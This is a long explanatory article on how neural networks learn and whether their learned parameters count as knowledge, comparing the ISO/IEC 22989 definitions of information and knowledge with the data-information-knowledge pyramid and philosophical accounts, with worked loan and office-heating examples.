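# Information and knowledge in AI systems, and whether a learned model's knowledge can be made human-readable

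## How a neural network learns, and what ISO/IEC 22989 is

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the outputs its makers want. Neural networks now translate between languages and write most of some companies' software, and people routinely describe them as having learned things. It is unclear what a network has once it has "learned" something, whether that counts as knowledge, and whether a person could ever read it.

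A bank that has trained a network to predict which borrowers will fail to repay can copy the model, run it on new applicants, and print every number inside it. If a regulator asks what the model has learned about people who have recently changed jobs, the bank can run it on ten thousand made-up applicants and report the results, which would be a decent experiment. But the bank can't look up the answer in the model's file, because the file contains only numbers, with no sentence about people who change jobs.

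The bank is invented, but anyone who runs a large network is in much the same position. The difficulty is partly technical and partly that people use the word "knowledge" in different ways. Two people can agree on every fact about the bank's model and still disagree about whether it knows anything, so it helps to start with written definitions.

### The standard

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, known as ISO/IEC 22989, is a 60-page dictionary of AI terms with explanatory chapters, published in July 2022. It is meant to give companies, governments and the drafters of other standards a shared vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee for information technology, whose AI subcommittee, SC 42, prepared the standard. Using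 it is voluntary, and ISO's catalogue lists it as free.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 lists "understanding", "knowledge" and "learning" among the terms it uses throughout, and disclaims any intention to anthropomorphize AI systems. It weakens this disclaimer slightly by adding that some systems "can rudimentarily simulate such characteristics". The standard's definition of knowledge is firmer and states that the term does not imply understanding.

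ISO/IEC 22989 is more widely used than most glossaries. CEN, the European standards committee, approved it on 26 June 2023, and the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) carries the notice "without any modification". National standards bodies across Europe then had until December 2023 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A technical report on computational approaches in AI (ISO/IEC, 2021) was based on the terminology before it was published, and ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, also takes its terms from it.

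ISO/IEC 22989 was published in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, but the definitions that matter here seem not to have changed since. A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology: Amendment 1* (2025), went out for a vote in August 2025. It adds entries for terms such as "token", "large language model" and "foundation model", but proposes no change to the definition of knowledge (entry 3.1.21) or to the clause that explains the concept (5.4). Voting closed in November 2025, and publication of the European version is planned for March 2027. The draft could still change before it is published.

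ISO/IEC registered a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 in October 2025, but its title doesn't indicate its subject. The 2026 Slovenian reissue of the standard also refers to a corrected version of the first edition, dated December 2025. The distributor DIN Media lists a correction to the French text. This is probably the same correction, in which case the English wording would not change.

### From numbers to a trained network

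ISO/IEC 22989 uses the older name "connectionism" to describe networks of interconnected units that "generally are simple computational units". A reader who can multiply and add can calculate a unit's output by hand.

A neural network takes only numbers as input, so any other kind of data must first be converted into numbers. A photograph, for example, becomes a list of pixel brightnesses. A bank might describe a loan applicant with three numbers: payments missed in the past year, debts as a fraction of yearly income, and years in the current job. An applicant with two missed payments, debts of 60% of income and three years in the job would be entered as 2, 0.6 and 3.

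One artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number called the bias. Let the weights be 0.8, 1.5 and −0.3 and the bias −1.0. Then the neuron computes:

0.8 × 2 + 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 3 − 1.0 = 0.6

It then passes the total through a fixed curve. A common choice is 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the total, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here 0.6 becomes about 0.65, and if this neuron were the whole model, the bank would read that as a 65% chance of default.

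The weights and the bias are the neuron's parameters, and the 0.65 is its activation. Arguments about what a model "contains" often confuse the two. Parameters stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas the model computes new activations for each input. For a different applicant, with no missed payments, debts of 20% of income and five years in the job, the same parameters give a total of −2.2 and an activation of about 0.10.

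A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs. Each subsequent layer takes the activations of the previous one as its inputs, and the last layer produces the output. A network with many layers is called "deep". Without the squeezing curve or some other nonlinear function between layers, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

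So far the weights have come from nowhere. In practice they start out random, and training corrects them. Say the first applicant above did in fact repay the loan. The right answer was 0 and the neuron produced 0.65, so it was too high by 0.65. For a neuron like this one, the standard correction moves each weight against the error, by an amount equal to the error times that weight's input times a small constant that engineers call the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.01 × 0.65 × 2, or about 0.013. The whole step looks like this:

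| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on missed payments | 0.800 | 0.787 |
| Weight on debt share | 1.500 | 1.496 |
| Weight on years in job | −0.300 | −0.319 |
| Bias | −1.000 | −1.006 |

After this one correction, the network's output for the same applicant is 0.62 instead of 0.65. Training makes an enormous number of such corrections, using a great many examples. In a network with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate in which direction, and how strongly, each parameter should change to reduce that error.

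The weight on years in the job moved furthest only because 3 was the largest of the three inputs. Nobody considered, and no part of the program checked, whether long service makes people repay their loans. If it does, later examples will keep pushing that weight the same way and the changes will add up; otherwise they will mostly cancel out. In this field, "learning" means this process of adjusting weights and its result, without anyone writing down what was learned.

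When training ends, the engineers save the parameters to a file. That file, together with a description of how the layers connect, is the model the bank can copy. The parameters usually stay fixed after that, but some systems keep adjusting them after release. ISO/IEC has a separate term for this, "continuous learning".

A language model is a network that does all this with text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each token in a fixed vocabulary has its own number. The model turns those numbers into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, the right answer is the token that came next in the original text. Because nobody has to label the text, developers can train these models on vast amounts of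 it. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

ISO/IEC's draft amendment defines a token as a unit of content that a model "treats as semantically meaningful". This seems generous, since many tokens are word fragments that mean nothing by themselves, and the software that splits text into tokens typically chooses them by how often they occur, not by meaning. The draft defines a large language model as one that "encodes the functioning of natural language with a large number of parameters", and a note explains that this functioning can include grammar and semantics. By this definition, a model's parameters can encode grammar, yet the file that stores them, which holds billions or more in today's large models, contains no written rules of grammar.

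### Rules and weights

AI did not have to turn out this way, and for decades much of it didn't. ISO/IEC calls the older approach symbolic AI: techniques that manipulate symbols "according to explicitly defined rules to obtain inferences". Its best-known product is the expert system, a program that packages what human specialists know about a field and uses it to solve problems. A bank's expert system for loans might contain this rule:

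> IF missed payments in the past year are 2 or more AND debts exceed 50% of yearly income, THEN refer the application to a loan officer.

A loan officer can read the rule, object to it, and change the 50 to a 40. If the regulator asks why the bank referred a particular applicant, the bank can cite the rule.

Neural networks belong to the other family, subsymbolic AI. ISO/IEC describes it as using "an implicit encoding of information", which the system can derive from experience or raw data. In a small example of such an encoding, three neurons, A, B and C, read the same three inputs as before, and a fourth neuron reads their activations and outputs the chance of default. All four use the curve given above. The weights are made up, and neuron A is the uncorrected neuron from the worked example.

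| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on missed payments | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Weight on debt share | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Weight on years in job | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weight in the output neuron | 2.4 | −1.1 | 0.9 |

The output neuron's bias is −1.2, which brings the total to sixteen parameters. The network outputs 63% for the applicant with two missed payments and 24% for the one with none. If the bank refers everyone above 50%, the network and the written rule give the same result for both applicants.

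No cell in the table contains the rule's threshold of two missed payments or its 50% limit on debt. The signs of the weights are also hard to interpret on their own. Missed payments raise the predicted risk through neuron B even though their weight in B is negative, because B itself has a negative weight in the output. The effect of debt depends on the applicant. Additional debt worth a fifth of income raises the first applicant's predicted risk from 63.5% to 64.3% but lowers the second's from 23.6% to 22.9%. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and it follows entirely from the sixteen numbers in the table, but hardly anyone would see it by looking at them. The bank's real model might have millions of parameters, and size is only one of the reasons such models are hard to read.

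ISO/IEC adds a second contrast, that symbolic AI "produces declarative outputs" while subsymbolic AI is statistical and has some probability of error. This contrast is weaker, because an expert can attach a probability to a written rule, and the rule can be wrong. A trained network can also be set up to give the same plain yes or no every time it processes the same applicant. The two families differ more reliably in where they hold information. Symbolic AI holds it in statements that somebody wrote and somebody else can read, while subsymbolic AI spreads it across numbers that only make sense together.

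Even so, some people prefer the table, because an expert system needs an expert who can state the rule. That is feasible for loans, but not for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph. People do this instantly but are very bad at explaining how in terms of pixels. A network needs only a large set of photographs labelled with the right answers, and it stores what it learns from them in weights like the ones above.

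## Information and knowledge as ISO/IEC 22989 defines them

Under ISO/IEC 22989, whether weights like these count as knowledge depends on entry 3.1.21, which defines knowledge as "abstracted information about objects, events, concepts or rules, their relationships and properties". The information must also be "organized for goal-oriented systematic use". The definition applies only to artificial intelligence. Several neighbouring entries cite an older standard as their source, but this one cites none, so the subcommittee probably wrote it from scratch.

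The definition is dense, and an example small enough to work by hand helps. A heater comes on in a cold office at 6 a.m. Every hour a thermometer sends a reading to a controller, the small computer that runs the heating. The readings are 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 degrees Celsius. From these the controller derives one rule, which it keeps:

T = 18 + 2h

Here T is the temperature and h is the number of hours since the heater came on.

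### From readings to a rule

On their own, the five numbers could be ages, prices or bus routes. In note 3, ISO/IEC treats data as the product of "abstraction or measurement from the world", and information as data with enough context to be interpretable. Here, the context is that the numbers are temperatures in degrees Celsius, taken hourly in one room starting at 6 a.m. Adding this context doesn't change the numbers. One common way to add context is data annotation, which has its own entry in the standard and attaches descriptive information to data "without any change to that data". A glossary at Leipzig University uses nearly the same example, a string of bits with a description of how to read them as temperatures in degrees Celsius.

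The next step is abstraction. The entry doesn't explain the word, but it ordinarily means dropping particulars and keeping what holds across them. The rule replaces five readings with two numbers, 18 and 2. No loss shows here, because the rule reproduces every reading exactly. If the thermometer had instead sent 18.1, 19.8, 22.0, 24.2 and 25.9, the straight line with the smallest total squared error would still be exactly T = 18 + 2h, but nobody could recover the tenths of a degree from it. The rule can also answer questions that no single reading answers. For example, it gives 23 degrees for half past eight, when the thermometer sent nothing. In the standard's terms, that is a prediction even if half past eight has already passed, because a prediction need not concern the future, according to a note to the entry for "prediction".

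Note 3 also lists abstraction as a way of creating data. A thermometer that reports 20, for example, leaves out the draught by the window and everything after the decimal point. So abstraction alone can't separate knowledge from data. Knowledge has to be abstracted further, but the entry doesn't specify how much further. Going from five readings to a rule seems far enough. Going from sixty readings an hour to an hourly average is harder to classify. The average seems more like a better reading than like knowledge, but the definition doesn't settle it.

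The numbers 18 and 2 also need organising, because something has to fix 18 as the starting temperature and 2 as the hourly rise. If a programmer swaps them, the controller forecasts 74 degrees for 10 a.m. A written formula can fix the roles, and so can the wiring of a program. For example, a single artificial neuron with h as its only input, a weight of 2, a bias of 18 and no squeezing curve computes the same temperatures. Note 2 allows information in "numeric or symbolic form", and since knowledge is by definition a kind of information, it can take either form too. Under the standard, a file of neural network weights can therefore hold knowledge even though it contains no statements, but it remains to be shown that any particular file holds something abstracted.

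"Goal-oriented" is the part of the definition with the most surprising consequence. ISO/IEC's entry for an AI system has humans set the objectives, so the goal here belongs to a building manager, who wants to know how warm the office will be. Another manager, who has had trouble with broken thermometers, could take the same five readings and want something else from them. Each reading is 2 degrees above the previous one. Allowing a degree either way, the controller could keep this:

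> While the heater is on, the reading rises by 1 to 3 degrees an hour. Report anything else as a fault.

On a later, colder morning, the office starts at 12 degrees and warms at the usual rate. The forecasting rule is 6 degrees too high all morning, while the fault rule correctly raises no alarm. The next day, the thermometer sticks at 22. The forecast happens to match the stuck reading at 8 a.m., but the fault rule already raised the alarm at 7, when the reading failed to rise. Forecasting therefore needs the starting temperature, which fault detection can discard. The one-degree margin isn't in the readings. Somebody chose it, presumably by weighing missed faults against false alarms. So the goal determines what to discard, and it can also add something to the knowledge that was never in the information.

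According to Note 1, knowledge "does not imply" a cognitive capability, so the controller can have knowledge about the office without understanding what warmth is. The note doesn't rule out that some AI systems have such a capability. Someone who argues that a network can't have knowledge because it doesn't understand anything is using the word in a different sense from the standard's. It is also a mistake to conclude that a network must understand because it has knowledge in the standard's sense.

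### Observed and retained

Clause 5.4 of the standard discusses the concept at more length and adds that information is what a system observes, while knowledge is what it retains from those observations. For the controller, the five readings are the information and the rule is the knowledge, so it would keep forecasting even if somebody deleted the readings.

"Observes" means little more than "receives as input". *Knowledge Representation Issues*, in the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, uses "observation" in the same way, for information that arrives from users, sensors or other sources while the system is running. According to the textbook, background knowledge lets an agent do something useful with observations, which don't supply rules directly. The controller can't act on a reading of 22 at 8 a.m. alone, but with the rule it can work out that the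 office is warming on schedule and will reach 24 in an hour.

"Retains" needs care, because a system can retain something from its observations without storing any of them. The online essay *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a computer that has to find a satellite and has only enough power to transmit once. As observations come in, the computer's configuration changes, making it better at locking on to the satellite's true position, and this changed configuration is what remains afterward. Training also changes a neural network's configuration, and the finished model's file needn't contain a copy of any training example.

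The contrast is fairly clear for the bank's model. The model receives three numbers about each applicant as input, while any knowledge it has about borrowers, in the standard's sense, is what it retained during training.

### Declarative and procedural knowledge

The standard also defines two forms of knowledge. Declarative knowledge (3.1.12) consists of facts, rules and theorems. Procedural knowledge (3.1.28) "explicitly indicates the steps to be taken" to solve a problem or reach a goal. Both definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 28* (1995), a glossary of basic AI concepts and expert systems.

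T = 18 + 2h is declarative. It states how temperature and time are related and leaves open what anyone should do about it. A note to 3.1.12 adds that, usually, a system has to translate declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge before it can process it. A processor carries out instructions, and an equation isn't an instruction. To forecast the temperature, the controller needs a procedure:

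1. Take the number of hours since the heater came on.
2. Multiply it by 2.
3. Add 18.

To have the office at 22 degrees by 9 a.m., it needs a different one:

1. Take the target temperature.
2. Subtract 18.
3. Divide by 2.
4. Switch the heater on that many hours before the deadline.

This gives 7 a.m. The two procedures do the arithmetic in opposite directions, and neither can replace the other, but both come from the same equation. This is the main advantage of declarative knowledge. If the manager installs a stronger heater that adds 3 degrees an hour, an engineer can change one number in the equation and derive both procedures again, instead of finding every place where a program multiplies or divides by 2. However, a person or a program has to translate the equation into procedures.

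When the loan officer edits a rule in an expert system, a general-purpose program in the system turns the new rule into steps that the officer never sees. That may be one reason the note includes the word "usually", although the program's work could equally count as automatic translation.

Cognitive scientists make a similar but slightly different distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. As Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, people can state declarative knowledge, whereas they exercise procedural knowledge in skilled performance, and they acquire procedural knowledge by compiling declarative knowledge into procedures. A learner driver recites the steps for changing gear, but a year later changes gear without reciting them and may be unable to list them. Cognitive scientists would still call this skill procedural knowledge, but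 it would not meet the ISO/IEC definition, which requires the steps to be explicit.

A trained network fits neither of the 1995 categories well. The sixteen parameters of the small loan network are not facts, rules or theorems about borrowers. They do come with definite steps of arithmetic, but a network of the same shape for forecasting office temperatures would go through the same steps, so those steps hardly indicate how to judge a borrower. The poor fit isn't surprising, because ISO/IEC wrote these definitions with expert systems in mind. It doesn't undermine the main definition, because nothing in 3.1.21 requires all knowledge to belong to one category or the other.

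### Hard cases

The office controller was an easy case, because its rule is both abstracted and retained. In some very common arrangements the two come apart.

A controller that saves every hourly reading for a year stores 8,760 readings. The log looks like knowledge by the contrast in clause 5.4, because the system has kept it, but it is only information by entry 3.1.21, because the system has abstracted nothing from it. Gao and colleagues' view agrees with the entry. They class sensor logs as observations and the log of an AI agent's actions as experience, and argue that people or programs can derive knowledge from both but that neither is knowledge by default.

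It is harder to deny that the log is knowledge when a program uses it. Suppose the controller forecasts by finding the same hour of the previous day in its log and repeating the number. The log is now organised by hour and systematically serves a goal, but nothing has been abstracted from it. On a strict reading, then, this controller makes decent forecasts without any knowledge. That sounds odd but has some merit, because the rule gives an answer for half past eight, when the log has no entry. The same question applies to networks, which can store some of their training examples nearly word for word.

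The strict reading is hard to reconcile, however, with the standard's own entry for declarative knowledge, which includes facts. "The office was at 18 degrees at 6 a.m. on Monday" is a fact, but it is also a single reading with its context. Gao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving abstraction out of their definition. They define knowledge as information that is organised so that it can be related to other knowledge, is reusable beyond the situation it came from, and has been judged by someone to be worth keeping for others to use. A bare fact, such as where a paper was published, can meet this definition. ISO/IEC's definition can include such facts only if "abstracted" is read very loosely, and then it no longer excludes the log.

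Chatbots raise the reverse problem. Suppose a user pastes a heating engineer's manual into a chatbot's prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The manual's content fully meets 3.1.21, because it is full of rules like T = 18 + 2h, which an engineer has abstracted from years of readings and organised for a purpose. But the chatbot only observes the manual. The model's weights don't change, and, as Gao and colleagues point out, what it picks up from its context window, the text it can process at once, is lost when the session ends. So the manual serves as information even though its content qualifies as knowledge. Even this role is not entirely clear, because chat software typically feeds the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. The system as a whole therefore keeps the manual for an hour or so, and the definition sets no minimum period.

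Many chatbots can also search a database and copy what they find into the prompt. Whether the AI retains the contents of that database depends on whether "the AI" means the model or the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that for today's neural networks, the model is the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. If the database is one of those components, the system retains everything in it, but the model only receives a few passages at a time, and erasing the database would not change the model's parameters.

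Companies have argued with regulators over this distinction. Sun and colleagues describe the case of Clearview AI, an American company whose facial recognition system was trained on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that its recognition algorithm was a separate component from its database of embeddings, and was therefore neutral and distinct from the data. An embedding here is a list of numbers that a network computes from a photograph of a face, and photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy law.

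The embeddings fit the definition of knowledge in 3.1.21 better than the photographs do, because a network has abstracted them from the pictures and the company has organised them for one goal, matching faces. Clearview may be right that this knowledge is outside the model, but it is still in the system. Storage in a database does little by itself to show whether something is knowledge, since a table can hold plain observations as easily as rules.

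The last hard case is a rule that is false. At 4 p.m., ten hours after the heater comes on, T = 18 + 2h gives 38 degrees, which no normal office heater would produce. Or the thermometer may read 2 degrees high, which makes every temperature the rule gives wrong. The controller still retains the rule, and the rule is still abstracted, organised and used for a goal. Neither the definition nor its notes mention truth. A system can therefore have false knowledge in the standard's sense, although in everyday English nobody can know something false, such as that Paris is in Spain.

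ISO/IEC treats a related term similarly. It calls the answers in labelled training data "ground truth", but adds in a note that the labels may not match the real world. Leaving truth out of the definition of knowledge is also sensible because engineers need a word for what is in a system before anyone has checked it. But a customer who reads that a product contains knowledge of credit risk will tend to assume that the knowledge is correct, which a vendor using the word in the ISO/IEC sense has not promised.

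Gao and colleagues propose a remedy for knowledge that people or programs write down. Each item should include the conditions under which it holds, its origin, and its status, including whether it is observed, inferred or only hypothesised. The controller's rule would then read "T = 18 + 2h for the first four hours after the heater comes on, inferred from five readings of one thermometer." That version does not cover 4 p.m., and an engineer can see from it which thermometer to check. Gao and colleagues concede that the format guarantees nothing, since the conditions can become wrong when someone merges or revises the items. It is also unclear how anyone would attach such a label to what a network has stored across a million weights.

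### Whether knowledge is a kind of information

Most of these cases are hard for the same logical reason. Entry 3.1.21 makes knowledge a kind of information, while clause 5.4 treats the two as separate categories, distinguished by what a system does with them. These accounts can't both be complete. If the controller sends its rule to a second controller, the second one observes the rule, so by clause 5.4 the rule is information. When the second controller stores the rule, the rule becomes knowledge, although its text hasn't changed. For the first controller, the rule was knowledge all along.

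Practice within AI doesn't settle the matter either. According to Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in many reasoning frameworks the program adds its observations to its background knowledge and no longer distinguishes the two. In others, including probabilistic reasoning and learning, they stay separate.

The tension between the entry and the clause is tolerable if the entry describes a kind of material and the clause describes how that material relates to a particular system. A system then has knowledge when it retains information that is abstracted and organised for a goal. The year of raw readings is not knowledge because it has not been abstracted, and the pasted manual stops being the system's knowledge when the session ends. This is an interpretation, since the entry never mentions retention. Its main advantage is that people have to name the system they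 are talking about, which the two sides in the Clearview dispute needed to do.

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *information* as knowledge about objects that "within a certain context, has a particular meaning". This makes information a kind of knowledge, whereas 3.1.21 makes knowledge a kind of information, so the two definitions together are circular. The Electropedia wording comes from a 2015 ISO/IEC vocabulary. The drafters of ISO/IEC 22989 took their definition of inference from that vocabulary but evidently chose not to take its definition of information.

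The word "data" has a similar problem. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Reference architecture of knowledge engineering* (2024) comes from the same subcommittee and adopts the terms of ISO/IEC 22989, but it defines data as a "reinterpretable representation of information", so information comes first and data is a way of recording it. In ISO/IEC 22989, data comes first and context turns it into information. Either order can describe the office temperature. The thermometer produces the number 20, which means something only once somebody supplies the unit and the time. Alternatively, the office has a certain warmth at 7 a.m., and "20" is one way to record it. People who assume different orders can misunderstand each other. The sequence from data through information to knowledge is older than any of these documents, and it has been criticized for about as long.

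ISO 5127, the 2017 vocabulary for information and documentation, is closer to the AI standard, because it also defines knowledge as information that has had something done to it. Its definition, which NATO's *knowledge* entry reproduces, is "Maintained, processed, and interpreted information." "Maintained" makes retention part of the definition, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 leaves it to clause 5.4. But "processed" is a much weaker requirement than "abstracted", since converting the office readings to Fahrenheit would be enough, and the definition doesn't mention a goal. "Interpreted" suggests that somebody has already interpreted the information, whereas for ISO/IEC 22989 it is enough that the information can be interpreted. If a technician cleans up the year of readings, works out what they show and files them, the file is knowledge under ISO 5127, but under the AI standard the technician still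 has to extract a rule. The controller's rule easily qualifies as knowledge under ISO/IEC 22989, but if nobody has ever looked at it, it qualifies under ISO 5127 only if a machine can do the interpreting.

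## Other accounts of what separates knowledge from information

The ISO/IEC definition is one of several accounts, and three test cases show where they differ. The first is a rock that has orbited the Earth for a billion years and bears traces of whatever has struck it. The second is a security camera that stores its footage and does nothing else with it. The third is a network that names the animal in a photograph. Every sheep in its training photographs stood on grass, and the network learned a rule that amounts to "mostly green means sheep". It correctly outputs "sheep" for a photograph of a sheep in a meadow, but it would output the same for the meadow alone.

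Under entry 3.1.21, the rock has no knowledge because nothing has abstracted its traces or organised them for a goal. The camera has none because it retains everything without abstracting it. The grass network does have knowledge, even though its rule is bad, because the definition doesn't require a good rule. The rule is abstracted, remains after training, and serves the goal of naming animals.

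### The pyramid

The sequence from data to information to knowledge often includes a fourth stage, wisdom, and textbooks commonly draw it as a pyramid. Rowley (2007), in *The wisdom hierarchy*, examined how widely read textbooks present the hierarchy and called it one of the "taken-for-granted" models of the information literature. One of its main sources is a 1989 paper by the systems theorist Russell Ackoff. For Ackoff, data are symbols that represent properties of objects and events. Information is data that someone has processed to answer questions such as who, where or how many. Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions. Wisdom is judgement about what is worth doing, and Ackoff thought nobody could ever assign it to a machine.

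The scheme works best when the data come from an instrument. A weather station records the lowest temperature each night, and these readings are data. A grower asks how cold April nights are on average, and a program calculates the answer, which is information. The grower then uses knowledge of how the greenhouse heating works to choose a heater setting based on that average.

Frické (2019), in *The Knowledge Pyramid*, objects that the steps don't follow from one another. Readings concern single cases, but a lot of what people call information concerns all cases, and no list of dangerous rattlesnakes implies that all rattlesnakes are dangerous. The heated office from the previous section has the same gap. Its five readings fit T = 18 + 2h perfectly, but they fit this just as well:

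T = 18 + 2h − 0.05h(h − 1)(h − 2)(h − 3)(h − 4)

The extra term is zero at each of the five hours when the thermometer sent a reading, so both formulas fit the readings equally well. At half past eight they differ by less than a tenth of a degree, but at 11 a.m. the first gives 28 degrees and the second gives 22. An engineer picks the straight line because it is simpler and because of what engineers already believe about heaters, so the engineer needs some knowledge already to learn more from the data.

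Frické similarly argues that it takes a theory of voltmeters to get from a needle pointing at 2 to a voltage of 2 volts. Frické also thinks the pyramid encourages people to collect data first and hope for meaning later, like the man in philosopher Karl Popper's story who wrote down everything he observed and left his notes to the Royal Society. Frické's earlier critique, *The knowledge pyramid* (2009), recommended abandoning the pyramid.

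This criticism applies only partly to ISO/IEC 22989. Entry 3.1.21 describes what knowledge is like but does not specify where it comes from. The criticism does refute the idea that knowledge is what remains after enough filtering, and readers can easily take the standard's notes to mean that.

On Ackoff's account, the rock's traces aren't even data until a geologist measures them, because they aren't symbols. The camera's footage is data, and it becomes information when a guard looks up who came in on Tuesday. The grass network probably counts as having knowledge, because it has a kind of know-how and Ackoff's account doesn't distinguish a skill from a trick that works on most photographs.

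### Being right by luck

Philosophers have mostly asked what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. The traditional answer, which goes back to Plato, is that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. For example, Mary knows there are five oranges on a table if she counts them correctly, but not if she guesses the right number without looking.

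In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that these three conditions aren't enough. In a well-known case of this kind, John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is also a sheep in the field that John can't see. His belief is true and, by ordinary standards, justified, but he is right only by luck. In the same way, a manager who reads the office thermometer that sticks at 22 gets the right temperature at 8 a.m. on an ordinary morning, even though the thermometer is broken.

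One repair is to require that the belief rest on nothing false. This rules out John's belief, because he mistook a dog for a sheep. But it doesn't seem to rule out a case in Goldman's 1976 paper *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn, and correctly believes it is a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have been fooled almost anywhere else he looked. Many people conclude that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Philosophers have since proposed many further conditions, but others have found counterexamples to them, and no version has won general agreement.

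Fred Dretske's 1981 account bears most directly on machines because it defines knowledge in terms of information. It holds that a person knows something is true when the information that it is true causes the person to believe it. A signal carries that information only if the probability that it is true, given the signal, is 1. The stuck thermometer shows 22 at every temperature, so its reading carries no information about the office, and the manager doesn't know the temperature even at 8 a.m. In Henry's district, the look of a barn doesn't carry the information that there is a barn.

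The requirement that the probability be exactly 1 is too demanding. A thermometer that goes wrong once in a million readings leaves a probability of 0.999999, so if the requirement is applied strictly, nobody who relies on it ever knows how warm a room is. Dretske answered that only relevant possibilities of error count. Somebody then has to decide which possibilities are relevant, and this raises the problem of the fake barns again. Ten fake barns in the same valley presumably matter, but one in the next county may not.

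The rock and the camera hold plenty of information in Dretske's sense. A pit that only a meteoroid could have made carries the information that a meteoroid struck. But neither object has beliefs, so neither knows anything. Even if the grass network's output counts as a belief, the network doesn't know that a sheep is present, because it also outputs "sheep" for empty meadows.

### Whether false information is information

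A falsehood can't have a probability of 1, so there is no false information in Dretske's sense. The philosopher Luciano Floridi reaches the same result by defining information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data. Frické argues similarly that false data isn't data, just as counterfeit money isn't money. Their opponents hold that form and meaning are enough, so a railway timetable full of mistakes still contains information, some of it false.

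In *Formalising the 'No Information without Data-representation' Principle*, Allo agrees with Floridi that information must be true, but for pragmatic reasons rather than as a matter of principle. People want information as a step towards knowledge, and false content can't be such a step if knowledge has to be true. This seems right, but someone who doesn't require knowledge to be true has no need to require it of information. ISO/IEC 22989 doesn't require either to be true.

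Allo also separates holding a piece of information from being informed. Suppose a timetable lists trains at 9:10 and 9:40, but the railway has cancelled both. A traveller infers from the timetable that there is a train between nine and ten, which is true only because of an unlisted extra at 9:25. The conclusion is true and comes from meaningful data, but the traveller hasn't been informed of it. In Allo's logic, being informed of something implies that it is true but doesn't require believing it. That would suit machines, since one could ask whether a network is informed that a photograph shows a sheep without first deciding whether networks believe anything. The grass network isn't informed, for the same reason as the traveller.

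### The philosophers' definitions tried on a language model

Researchers often credit a language model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the sentence is rephrased. The paper restates five definitions of knowledge from philosophy so that they can apply to a language model. In these versions, a model believes a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives.

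They illustrated the differences with one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one fact, that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, and that they lay eggs. It also answered that mammals don't lay eggs. Three of the definitions give these verdicts:

- **True belief**, where the model must also believe whatever follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. The model fails, because its two answers about eggs together imply that platypuses aren't mammals.
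- **Justified true belief.** The model passes, because when asked to explain step by step it listed the right features of mammals and of platypuses.
- **Belief that leads to correct predictions** on relevant matters most of the time, a view taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin. The model passes, because most mammals indeed don't lay eggs.

The failure seems harsh, because many zoologists would say that mammals don't lay eggs, just as they would say that dogs have four legs. The answer creates a contradiction only if it means that no mammal ever lays eggs. The pass for justification seems too generous. Fierro and colleagues caution that someone has to verify the steps of such an explanation, but even a flawless explanation might have played no part in producing the answer.

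Linda Zagzebski's definition best fits the grass network. It requires a believer to reach the truth through intellectual virtue, by aiming at it, and not by accident. Fierro and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to test a model for intellectual virtue, but they point to a partial method. Researchers remove a crucial part of the question and discard any fact the model still gets right, since it must have been guessing. The equivalent for the grass network would be to paint the sheep out of the image and run the network again.

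The remaining definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge is basic and cannot be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. Fierro and colleagues restate this as the fact being in the model's "knowledge bank". This is the loosest of their restatements, because Williamson's claim is about the concept of knowledge, not a store in the mind. They advise against using it, since on the simplest reading a model would know whatever it outputs.

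They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular overall, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it. Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, and 54% said they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. These groups are small (34% of the computer scientists is about 13 people), and they were judging the models of 2024. Better models might change some minds, but they won't resolve the part of the disagreement that Fierro and colleagues trace to different definitions of knowledge.

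### Knowledge in the eye of an observer

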